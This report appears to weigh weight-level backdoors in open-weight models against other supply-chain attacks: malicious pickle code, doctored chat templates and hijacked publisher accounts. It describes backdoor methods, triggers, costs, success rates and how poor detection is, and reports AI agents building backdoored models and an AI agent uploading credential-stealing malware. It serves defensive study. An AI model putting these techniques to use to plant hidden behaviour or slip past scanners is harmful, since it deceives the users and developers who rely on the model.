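# How serious weight-level tampering is compared with other model supply chain threats

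## What a downloaded model contains and how each part can be attacked

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer publishes for anyone to download and run on their own hardware, rather than through a company's servers. Most reach users through a model hub, a public site for uploading and downloading models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. A model's supply chain consists of the people, files and programs between its training and its use, and an attacker can interfere at several points along it.

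Weight-level tampering is one way to interfere with a model. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and an attacker who changes them can give the model behaviour that its users don't know about. Researchers have done this in experiments, and have put at least one such model, PoisonGPT, on a public hub as a demonstration. Other attackers leave the weights unchanged and instead hide a malicious program in the model's files (investigators have found working examples on the hubs), rewrite the text and settings that accompany the weights, or take over a trusted publisher's account. How weight-level tampering compares with these alternatives depends partly on which files a download contains and what a computer does with each of them.

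### From the publisher to the running model

Suppose a company trains a chat model and releases it on the hub. It saves the weights as a checkpoint, which is one or more large files, and uploads them from its account along with smaller files: a configuration file that gives the number and size of the model's layers, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes, a chat template, and sometimes Python code. A user's program downloads these files, assembles the model in memory and runs text through it. If the user also connects the model to tools, so that its output can cause actions such as running commands, the model becomes an agent. The program that supplies the tools and decides which requested actions to carry out is the agent's harness.

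For years, the usual format for model weights was the pickle file, which contains instructions for Python to rebuild saved data. Opening the file runs those instructions, which can include importing a function from a Python module on the machine and calling it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that runs an inserted line of code and then loads the saved data as normal. PyTorch, the software library that made pickle its default, also has a restricted mode for opening these files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes this mode as accepting only arrays of numbers and other simple data, and refusing to import anything.

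Hugging Face designed another format, safetensors, to eliminate the problem. A safetensors file contains a header that lists the arrays, followed by the arrays as raw numbers, and has no place for instructions. An outside audit found no critical flaw that would let such a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Safetensors has since become the default format on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). But the format only protects against code execution. It doesn't check whether the numbers are the ones the developer trained, so a file with tampered weights is still a valid safetensors file.

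Many users never open the developer's own files. A large model in its original form needs more memory than most personal computers have, so people run a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Most of these copies use GGUF, a single-file format that packs weights, settings and chat template together. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026, and that GGUF accounted for roughly 89.5 per cent of quantized releases there. Developers typically publish the full-precision weights and leave the conversion to volunteers.

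A copy quantized by a volunteer is harder to check. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, includes a field for the name of whoever quantized the model, but the field is only text that the uploader fills in. Quantization also changes the stored numbers, so a user who compares the copy with the developer's file will find a mismatch whether or not the volunteer was honest. If the volunteer recorded the exact settings, repeating the conversion and comparing the results would be a better test, but it requires the hardware and time that the user was trying to save.

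An adapter is a file of extra weights, much smaller than the model itself, that a user adds to change the model's style or fit it to a task. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights. A user who has carefully verified the base model file may therefore still be running a compromised model.

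Some releases need their own code to work. A configuration file can't describe a newly invented kind of layer, so researchers ship Python files that tell the user's software how to compute it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes these files only if the user switches on an option called "trust_remote_code". The files then have the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74 per cent) and in 4.65 per cent of repositories on ModelScope, a smaller hub. The share of users who encounter the option could be much higher, because these figures count a popular model only once, and Siddiq and colleagues illustrate loading code with DeepSeek-R1, whose release led to a wave of copies in early 2025.

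The chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the one continuous stretch of text that a chat model processes. In an example from NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, a developers' blog post, the template wraps a user's "Hi there!" in markers that show whose turn it is and where the turn ends. Working templates also format tool descriptions, images and reasoning, and may be hundreds of lines long. The script runs at every exchange, and any text it adds reaches the model in the same stream as the operator's instructions.

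The software that runs the model can also be attacked. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 file formats by whether they can carry code, and listed GGUF and safetensors among those with no known way to do it. But a safe format doesn't protect the user if the program that reads it is flawed. Fogel and colleagues describe a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models. The program executed chat templates without restricting what they could do, so a hostile template could run commands on the user's machine. Digregorio and colleagues searched for such flaws in loading features that vendors had presented as secure, including the "safe mode" of the Keras library, and found six previously unreported ones, each sufficient to run arbitrary code.

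### Four routes for an attacker

To tamper with weights, an attacker needs a copy of the model, the means to edit or retrain it, and a way to get people to download the result. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download a copy. The harm occurs when the model produces the output the attacker wanted, not when the victim opens the file. The model may produce that output only under a condition the attacker chose, such as a phrase, a date or a type of task. This condition is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it activates is a backdoor. The tampered file contains different numbers from the original, but no line that an analyst could read and identify as malicious. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers ordinary vulnerability scanning of model files useful against some supply chain risks, but says that detecting poisoned weights will require new methods.

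An attack through code that runs on loading requires less. The attacker puts a program in a pickle file or among a release's Python files, and the victim has to open it with software that will execute it. The program doesn't depend on the model, so it can do damage as soon as the file is loaded and can reach anything the user's account can access. This kind of attack also leaves the most evidence, because the instructions are in the file and running them may start processes and open network connections that security software can watch for. Hugging Face lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones, though it warns that the check isn't foolproof. Python files seem to get less attention. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners over the repositories they collected, and none flagged anything in the code that runs on loading. There may have been little to find,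 but these scanners mainly examine packed model files.

An attacker can also republish a model with altered text or settings and leave the weights unchanged. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, a modified chat template adds the attacker's instructions to the conversation whenever a chosen phrase appears, and otherwise works as before. To the user, this could look just like a backdoor in the weights, but the attacker doesn't have to train anything, only edit a script and upload the file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also mention the tokenizer, which an attacker can alter to change how dangerous strings in the input are split into pieces. The harm again occurs when the model is used. The change to the template is readable but easy to overlook, since it adds fewer than ten lines to a file that may have hundreds. Anyone who has the original template can compare the two and usually tell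 what the change does, which is not usually possible with a difference between two sets of weights.

An attacker can steal or imitate a publisher's identity to deliver one of the other changes to people who would never have downloaded from a stranger. Stealing an identity takes the publisher's password or access token, a string that lets a program upload on the publisher's behalf. Imitation takes only a convincing name, and Zhao and colleagues describe an easy way to get one by registering a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. The harm occurs when the delivered change takes effect. Evidence of the attack can be found in logins, token use and upload history, much of which only the publisher and the hub can see. Publishers can sign their uploads cryptographically, which proves where a file came from but not that it is safe. Because identity theft delivers a change rather than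 making one, a single incident can belong to two routes. A thief who uses a stolen account to spread a tampered checkpoint has both stolen an identity and altered weights, and a tally of incidents has to allow for that overlap.

### What counts as weight-level tampering

Weight-level tampering means changing a checkpoint's weights to give the model behaviour that whoever makes the change hides from its users. Any method counts, including editing the weights directly, training the model further, and planting bad examples in an honest developer's training data. A malicious adapter also counts, because the model computes with its weights as it does with any others. *Poison AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, covers the same range of methods but doesn't require concealment, the condition that settles most doubtful cases.

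If someone trains a released model further on legal documents and publishes it as a legal model, that disclosed fine-tune is not tampering, even if the weights change a great deal. But the publisher has to disclose the model's behaviour, not merely the fact that it was trained. If the publisher also made the model recommend one particular law firm whenever a certain city comes up, and didn't disclose this, the release has been tampered with.

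An openly "uncensored" model, whose publisher has trained away its refusals, also falls outside the definition, because the person who downloads it gets what the publisher advertised. It may still do real harm, perhaps more than many backdoors. NIST similarly treats the removal of refusals as a way of enabling misuse, separate from model poisoning, although both depend on the ability to modify a model's parameters.

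Malware that is stored in a model file but never used as weights belongs with malicious code. MITRE also gives it a separate entry, *Embed Malware*. Fogel and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, mention a less clear case in which researchers hid malware in the least significant bits of the weights themselves. This changes the numbers the model computes with, but the model works as before, and the malware stays inert until another program extracts and runs it. Because the weights only carry the malware, this too counts as malicious code rather than weight-level tampering.

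The hardest case to classify is hidden behaviour that the original developer trained in deliberately. "Tampering" is an odd word for it, since nobody has interfered with anyone else's work, but it counts because training changes the weights and a backdoor is no better for the user when the developer put it there. Both catalogues support this reading. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers new models as well as altered copies of existing ones, and NIST includes pre-trained models that their makers designed maliciously. The usual checks don't work in this case, because there may be no clean original to compare with and the signature on the file is genuine. A bias or fault that the developer trained in unknowingly is a defect rather than tampering, unless someone else planted it through the data.

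### A yardstick for "serious"

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. Those three terms are too coarse for comparing the four routes, which differ a good deal in matters such as timing and repair. Six questions separate them better:

- How often do attackers attempt it? Incidents answer this, and published experiments do not.
- How many users does it reach? This includes people who use a product built on the download and have never heard of the model.
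- How often does it work? For altered weights that might be the share of triggered conversations in which the model misbehaves, and for a pickle file the share of victims whose software executes the code.
- How much harm does a success do? Experiments stop at different endpoints, the last step they measure, and a wrong sentence is a long way from a stolen password.
- How long does it last unnoticed?
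- How hard is it to undo? Deleting a file is easy. Replacing every password that malware may have copied takes longer. NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived both users' own fine-tuning and additional safety training, so models that people derive from a tampered checkpoint may have to go as well.

An attack can score low on the question of frequency and high on the question of duration, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *t* be the share of uses that set off the attack and *d* the share of those events that lead someone to discover it. If each use is independent of the others, discovery takes 1/(*t* × *d*) uses on average. Say that one harmful event in a hundred gives the attack away. A malicious pickle file that acts every time someone opens it then lasts about 100 openings. A backdoor whose trigger turns up in one conversation in 10,000 lasts about a million conversations.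 (The figures are invented, and the real values of *t* and *d* are mostly unknown.)

A rare trigger delays discovery but doesn't by itself increase the damage, because the average number of harmful events before discovery is 1/*d* in both examples, about 100. The delay gives more people time to install the model and build on it, and it lets the attacker save those events for more valuable victims. Total harm goes up only if the events are also harder to recognise or if each one does more damage. A subtly wrong answer may well be harder to recognise than a strange network connection, but that needs evidence for each attack.

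In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorts attacks on agents by when they take effect, puts payloads in weights into the slowest class, and argues that the slowest threats have the highest impact. The argument rests on one person's coding of 116 research papers, so it reflects what researchers have studied more than the harm victims have suffered.

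MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that contains the entries above, gives a rough public indication of how frequent attacks are by grading techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes the entries, poisoned weights are graded "demonstrated" and embedded malware "realized". These grades can't distinguish untried attacks from undetected ones. A short record of incidents is weaker evidence of rarity for an attack that produces few visible events, and so few reports, than it is for malicious code.

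## What laboratory demonstrations of tampered weights have shown

Experiments with tampered weights differ most in what they count as a successful attack. Some count a false answer, while others count an unsafe line of code or text that an agent's harness would read as a tool call. A success rate of 100 per cent can therefore mean very different things, and none of the researchers below measured damage to a user or a computer.

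### False statements and missing refusals

The best-known early demonstration is PoisonGPT. In 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing a product to prove where models come from, used a published method for editing weights directly to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that the edited model named Yuri Gagarin when asked who first set foot on the moon, but answered another question correctly. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original model's by 0.1 per cent. So the edit hadn't damaged the model broadly, but a test about toxic language could not detect a false claim about the moon. Huynh and Hardouin did not report the cost or how often the false answer appeared across different wordings.

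Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that it was downloaded a little over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false answer. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that those who downloaded the model probably knew about the backdoor, that nobody was likely to have used it in a product, and that the consequences were minor.

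Making such an edit no longer takes much expertise. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to alter models that check images for prohibited content, so that a faint pattern in an image would make the model rate it safe. They tried two agents on each of three models. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six runs, and the other five cost between $10 and $29 each. With the pattern present, the altered models passed 93 to 100 per cent of the images they would otherwise have flagged, and their accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points. Some backdoors survived quantization, which stores a model at lower precision, but several of the altered models then began to fail on ordinary images too, which a user would soon notice.

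*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from Fujitsu and the security company Pillar Security, describes tampering with a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is open-weight and has 176 billion weights. Like some other recent models, it contains a memory, a big table of learned values that the model looks up using short runs of words from the input. A small group of other weights controls how those values enter the computation. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues changed only this group, which makes up 0.019 per cent of the model, and the training took a few hours on one data-centre GPU.

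The hidden behaviour was to stop refusing harmful requests when a chosen phrase appeared. Fogel and colleagues made two altered versions and tested each on requests it hadn't seen in training, from the public collections HarmBench and AdvBench. They wrapped every request in text meant to coax a model past its refusals. These are the shares of requests that got a harmful and usable answer:

| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
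|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The two middle rows rule out two alternative explanations, that the phrase itself confuses the model or that the training weakened its refusals generally. An AI judge scored the answers, and a person who reviewed all 165 from the last row disagreed with it on two. A different trigger phrase worked on 67 per cent of HarmBench requests. Fogel and colleagues also asked one of the altered versions 100 factual questions to check its ordinary behaviour. It got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not test ordinary work such as coding or long conversations.

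This backdoor gives harmful answers to whoever types the trigger. It makes more sense as an attack on a company that offers the model to the public and relies on its refusals than as a way to get harmful answers, because anyone who wants those can download an openly uncensored model. BadEngram is more useful as evidence of where a backdoor can be, because a check of every weight outside the memory component would find nothing wrong. Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that compares the whole download with a list signed by the publisher, and it caught the change.

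### Insecure code

A backdoored coding model can do harm when someone runs its code, even if nobody believes a false statement. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a developer's blog post from early 2025, introduced an example called BadSeek. The developer altered only the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model from Alibaba, in 30 minutes on one GPU. In the post's examples, BadSeek adds a script tag to the web pages it writes, and the tag loads code from the developer's site. Anyone who published such a page would let that site run code in visitors' browsers.

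The developer gave examples but no success rate, and no benchmark to support the claim that BadSeek otherwise behaves like the original. The backdoor would trigger often, because people frequently ask for web pages, and anyone who reads the code can see the extra line. Asking BadSeek what its instructions were also exposed the tampering. The developer argued that code review may come too late, because programmers run code on their own machines before anyone reviews it. That is plausible, but the BadSeek experiment didn't test it.

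The security company AISLE published a much better measured experiment in July 2026. For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained an adapter for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single GPU, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30. Each model was supposed to fix security bugs normally, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it was also supposed to insert one line that prints a harmless message to the system log.

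Mada tested all five models on the same 941 bug-fixing prompts. Every model inserted the line in response to all 613 kernel prompts and none of the other 328, and still applied the correct fix every time. Most of the kernel prompts concerned four files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models had learned to recognise kernel code in general and hadn't just memorised file names. Some of the other 328 prompts came from similar code, including other operating systems written in the same language. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero insertions in 328 prompts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent, at which a busy team might see the line appear in non-kernel code.

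This is the strongest evidence so far that a backdoor can be both reliable and specific, and that an ordinary feature of someone's work can trigger it. It is weaker evidence about the kernel. The backdoor inserted the same fixed line into every file, whereas a real attacker would want a security flaw that fits the surrounding code and looks innocent. Mada expects that a model could learn to do this, but didn't test it. Mada also expects that a reviewer who sees a correct fix would approve the patch, but no reviewers took part. The two patches printed in the article change functions of only a few lines each, so it's hard to know how the models would handle a long, messy change to real kernel code.

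### Text formatted as a tool request

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports experiments with outputs closer to the kind that can make an agent act. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, tried to implant hidden outputs in 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters. The target output was either a short marker word or a longer text formatted as a tool request. An attempt counted as a success if the exact target appeared anywhere in one response to the trigger.

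The paper's headline result is for the marker word in Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters. The altered copy differs from the original in 6,092 of its stored numbers, about 0.0002 per cent, and the insertion took 332 seconds. To find out whether Phi-2 had changed in other ways, Tanveer ran the original and the altered copy on eight ordinary prompts and compared their predictions at each position. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original gives to *x* as the next piece of text, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered copy gives it, the difference at that position is

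D = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)),

summed over every possible next piece. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. The average for Phi-2 was 0.000015, far below the limit of 0.01 that Tanveer had set, and the two copies agreed on the likeliest next piece at every position. For comparison, two copies of an older model, GPT-2, that Tanveer trained on the same text with different random seeds differed by 0.0566.

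Eight prompts is a very small sample, and Tanveer measured predictions along the prompts, not the quality of complete answers. Phi-2 was also the exception, because two other altered models that Tanveer checked the same way, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, could still produce the marker but had average differences of 0.133 and 4.678. The edit damaged Phi-4-mini so badly that it could hardly predict ordinary text. Of the 18 models, eight produced the marker at the standard edit strength, two more did after stronger edits, and one more did with a different trigger. The other seven attempts failed or were incomplete.

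Tool requests were harder. Tanveer reports full results for ten models, and three (GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B) produced the whole request. Mistral-7B took a little over two hours and Qwen3-8B nearly three. Phi-2 failed after more than an hour. The paper's striking figures, 0.0002 per cent and 332 seconds, apply to the marker word, not the tool request. Tanveer reports no model that both produced a complete tool request and passed the test of ordinary behaviour.

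Even a complete tool request is only text. It can compromise a computer only if the agent's harness recognises it as a request, the user's settings permit the action, and the command works on that machine. A marker word fails the first condition, since no harness treats a stray word as a command. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that harnesses also expect different formats, so a request that works in one may do nothing in another. Tanveer states that the marker result doesn't demonstrate remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Other researchers, including Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) in *Trained to betray*, have taken backdoored agents further, and the later discussion of agents covers their results.

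Tanveer also built a scanner that looks for backdoors without needing the original model. It feeds the suspect model unusual inputs and examines the responses for requests to take actions. Tanveer ran it on 22 models, and it could return one of three verdicts:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered models (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean models (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's "backdoored" verdict was right every time, which would be useful to an investigator. Its "suspicious" verdict was nearly worthless, because every clean model received it. The scanner cleared no models, so a company that required clearance could not run any. These results probably overstate the scanner's accuracy, since Tanveer adjusted its rules using some of the same models, and several of the altered models are variants of each other.

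The edit to Phi-2 was easy to detect by comparing the model with a trusted copy of the original. Tanveer calculated how much each row of weights had changed, and the most altered row was 226 standard deviations from the average. Tanveer then completed nine attempts at less conspicuous edits, across five models, but none produced the target. The comparison also flagged a harmless fine-tune, so a large difference shows that someone changed the model but doesn't show why.

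### The comparison with xz-utils

Tanveer's paper includes a table comparing the Phi-2 experiment with the attack on xz-utils, a compression library used in many Linux systems. In that attack, discovered in 2024, someone spent about two years earning the project's trust and then slipped a backdoor into its releases, which could have given them access to many servers. The table puts those two years next to Phi-2's 332 seconds. Tanveer calls the comparison illustrative and warns that it doesn't control for differences in effort or impact, but a reader who sees only the two numbers will conclude that tampering with weights is far easier.

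The two figures cover different work. The xz attacker needed two years to get into a position to publish code that other people would install automatically, and changing the code was a much smaller part of the work. Tanveer's 332 seconds covers only the change to Phi-2, not distribution. An attacker with a tampered model would still have to steal a publisher's account, build a reputation or imitate a name to reach users. PoisonGPT imitated a name and got about 40 downloads. The outcomes aren't comparable either, because the xz backdoor would have given an intruder access to servers, while the altered Phi-2 printed a word.

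Tampering is harder to detect in model weights than in a software library whose source code is available. Programmers can read the library's code, and for some software they can rebuild the program from source and confirm that the result matches what they downloaded. Model weights have no readable source. Huynh and Hardouin add that even if a developer published everything needed to repeat the training, doing so wouldn't verify the weights, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to produce the same weights twice.

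### From a feasible attack to a serious threat

People who cite these experiments as evidence of a serious threat usually rely on an argument with five premises:

1. Inserting a backdoor is cheap.
2. Ordinary tests miss it.
3. People will download the model.
4. The trigger will occur.
5. Harm will follow.

If people use a tampered model *N* times, the expected number of harmful events is *N* × *r* × *s* × *h*, where *r* is the share of uses in which the trigger occurs, *s* is the share of those in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and *h* is the share of those that end in harm. Most of the experiments above were designed to measure *s*. Raising *s* from 50 to 100 per cent only doubles the total, while *N* could range from a few dozen to many millions.

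The experiments support the premise that weight-level tampering is cheap. Five separate groups or individuals altered models for sums that a hobbyist could afford, and Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, studied whether a general-purpose language model could do the job from a written instruction. The published costs leave out failed attempts and the researchers' time, and a backdoor that has to withstand a determined search in a very large model may cost far more. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one contestant's account of a public puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, the organisers reportedly spent 20,000 GPU-hours on backdoors in three models of 671 billion parameters each. Low cost also doesn't set weight-level tampering apart from other supply chain threats, since even a thirty-dollar alteration costs more than editing a chat template,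 which is free.

Someone who tries out a tampered model on a few tasks, or looks up its benchmark scores, probably won't notice the tampering. Inspecting the weights works better. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent only the weights of each model, and it flagged every altered model and no clean ones. In a larger test by Zeng and colleagues, a similar detector caught 91.4 per cent of altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean ones.

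A detector with those rates would help a company check one model before using it, but it wouldn't be much use to a hub. If one model in 1,000 had been tampered with (an invented figure), a detector scanning 100,000 models would catch 91 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 9,700 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The true share of tampered models is probably much lower, which would make real alarms even rarer among the false ones. Attackers may also adapt once such detectors are in common use.

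PoisonGPT is the only one of these demonstrations that put a disguised model in front of the public, and its 40 or so downloads are weak evidence that people download altered models from strangers. Mada cites it as proof that the attack "has already happened in the wild", which overstates the case given what PoisonGPT's own maker said about it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, provides better evidence. It found more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated", another word for uncensored, in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. An attacker could plausibly hide a backdoor in such a model, since its users expect the weights to differ from the original.

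Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, though a download doesn't necessarily mean someone was harmed. The main campaign used malware hidden in the model file and a doctored chat template, not altered weights. This supports the premise that people will download a malicious model, but slightly weakens the case that attackers need to alter the weights.

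Researchers put the backdoor's trigger in the prompt themselves, so their results don't measure how often it would appear in real use. That depends on who has to supply it. In AISLE's experiment and in BadSeek, the victim supplies the trigger during normal work, by editing kernel code or asking for a web page. The attacker can wait for this to happen, but can't control when the backdoor fires or who sees it. With BadEngram and the image checkers, the attacker has to send the phrase or picture, which requires knowing which services run the tampered model and being able to reach them. This excludes most people who run a model privately on their own machines, so the natural targets are public services such as content moderation.

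The premise that tampering causes harm has the least support. Mada's extra line and Tanveer's marker word were harmless by design. The altered Qwen model gave harmful answers that someone could have used, but Fogel and colleagues judged only the text, not what anyone might do with it. An extra line in a patch does damage only if it contains a real flaw and gets past the people and programs that check the code. How much a wrong verdict from an image checker matters may depend on whether the platform has other safeguards. Researchers could measure some of this safely, and doing so would do more to settle the argument than another success rate close to 100 per cent. They could give programmers a tampered coding model with a harmless payload, under an agreement that let the researchers disclose the details afterwards, and count how many of the inserted lines passed review.

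## Whether any tampered checkpoint has been confirmed in real use

As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a tampered checkpoint that an attacker used against real victims. Several incidents come close, and some writers treat tampering as something that already happens. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts. For a confirmed case, the evidence would have to establish four things:

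1. Someone altered the weights, and the harmful behaviour comes from them rather than from code or a chat template.
2. Whoever did it concealed the behaviour.
3. The purpose was hostile, which rules out demonstrations and accidents of training.
4. The model reached people who didn't know about the behaviour.

These are the strongest candidates:

| Candidate | Altered weights | Concealment | Hostile purpose | Unwitting users |
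|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT (2023) | Yes | Partly | No | Doubtful |
| Hub models that carry malware | Not shown | Yes | Usually | Yes, in some cases |
| Sabotage at ByteDance (2024) | Alleged | Yes | Yes, according to ByteDance | Colleagues only |
| DeepSeek-R1 (tested in 2025) | Yes, in the developer's own training | Not established | Not established | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder (tested in 2026) | Yes, in the developer's own training | Not established | Not established | Yes |

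### PoisonGPT and the phrase "in the wild"

PoisonGPT has the best-documented change to its weights. Mithril Security edited the model to give a false answer about the moon landing, and concealed the change to some extent. The model's page didn't mention the false answer. Mithril had also been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand without revealing that it would upload the model, according to a statement by its chief executive, Huynh, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. But Mithril wanted to publicise a risk that its own product addressed, and Hugging Face, in a reply in the same entry, called the company's framing "an advertisement for their company". PoisonGPT therefore fails the test of hostile purpose. It may also fail the test of unwitting users, because the 40 or so people who downloaded it probably knew what it was.

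Mada nevertheless relies on PoisonGPT for the claim that tampering has "already happened in the wild". *PoisonGPT: Weaponizing AI for disinformation*, published by the security company Barracuda in September 2025, describes the same model and concludes that there was not yet a confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public. The two articles agree on the facts, but Mada counts any tampered model that leaves the laboratory, while Barracuda counts only those that attackers release. Barracuda's reading is better because security researchers normally use "in the wild" for attacks on real victims. MITRE's catalogue, as copied on PromptRiskDB, makes the same distinction. It labels PoisonGPT an "exercise" and uses "incident" for a set of Hugging Face models that gave an attacker control of the victim's computer when loaded.

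More recent reporting supports Barracuda. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, from July 2026, reports that US officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models but that nobody has firmly established that they exist. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relays a similar conclusion about major Chinese models from Viola Zhou, a reporter at the technology publication Rest of World. These statements concern only well-known Chinese models and public evidence. They don't cover an altered copy from an obscure uploader or anything that intelligence agencies have kept secret.

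An April 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, takes the opposite view and calls backdoored weights "not a theoretical problem" but a well-established feature of open-weight models. Just before this claim, it describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker could poison a model through its training data, but not that any attacker has done so.

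### What the counts of "malicious models" include

None of the hundreds of malicious models reported on Hugging Face is a confirmed case of weight tampering. The counts mostly refer to a different attack, in which a model contains malicious code. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, describes backdoors that consist only of "a subtle change in numerical weights", but it illustrates the danger with a study by another security company, JFrog, that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. Finding such code doesn't involve testing what a model has learned, so all 400 models could have had ordinary weights.

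Verma and Patel add to the confusion by using EvilModel as their example of "weight-level manipulation". EvilModel is a 2021 demonstration of malware stored in a model's weights. It counts as malicious code rather than weight tampering because the weights only carry the malware.

One of their case studies, a supply chain compromise in 2023, is recorded as an exercise in MITRE's catalogue, which they give as the source. Their description sounds like a confirmed case, saying that "AI models poisoned" through cloud registries reached users through trusted channels. Trend Micro's researchers had found registries that outsiders could write to, and described how an attacker might replace the models stored there.

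Some "malicious models" have no weights at all. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog discovered in November that an AI agent had uploaded a supposed fine-tune of Llama with a program for stealing passwords and keys in place of the weights. About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model without weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. A tally of malicious models would include these uploads even though they had no weights to tamper with. The main campaign that Düzgün found in November didn't rely on altered weights either.

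### The sabotage at ByteDance

People sometimes cite an incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as an example of real model poisoning. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

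ByteDance didn't publish a technical account. Chinese press reports at the time attributed the sabotage to code that ran when colleagues loaded checkpoint files. If so, it was a malicious code attack by an insider who already had access to the machines. Anonymous accusers also alleged that the intern had altered colleagues' weights. Even if that is true, the apparent aim was to ruin experiments, not to give a model hidden behaviour, and nobody has reported that an altered checkpoint left the company. The incident shows that someone with access to a training cluster may be willing to sabotage it, and that the affected colleagues may take a while to find out why their work is failing.

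### Chinese models that write weaker code for some customers

The hardest cases to classify are models with undisclosed, potentially harmful behaviour that their developers may not have intended. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

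For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent every combination to the model five times. This produced 250 responses per description and 30,250 in total. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the security of the code. Another language model graded the responses, and its verdicts on which code was vulnerable were 91 per cent accurate on a sample of 85 that a person had also graded.

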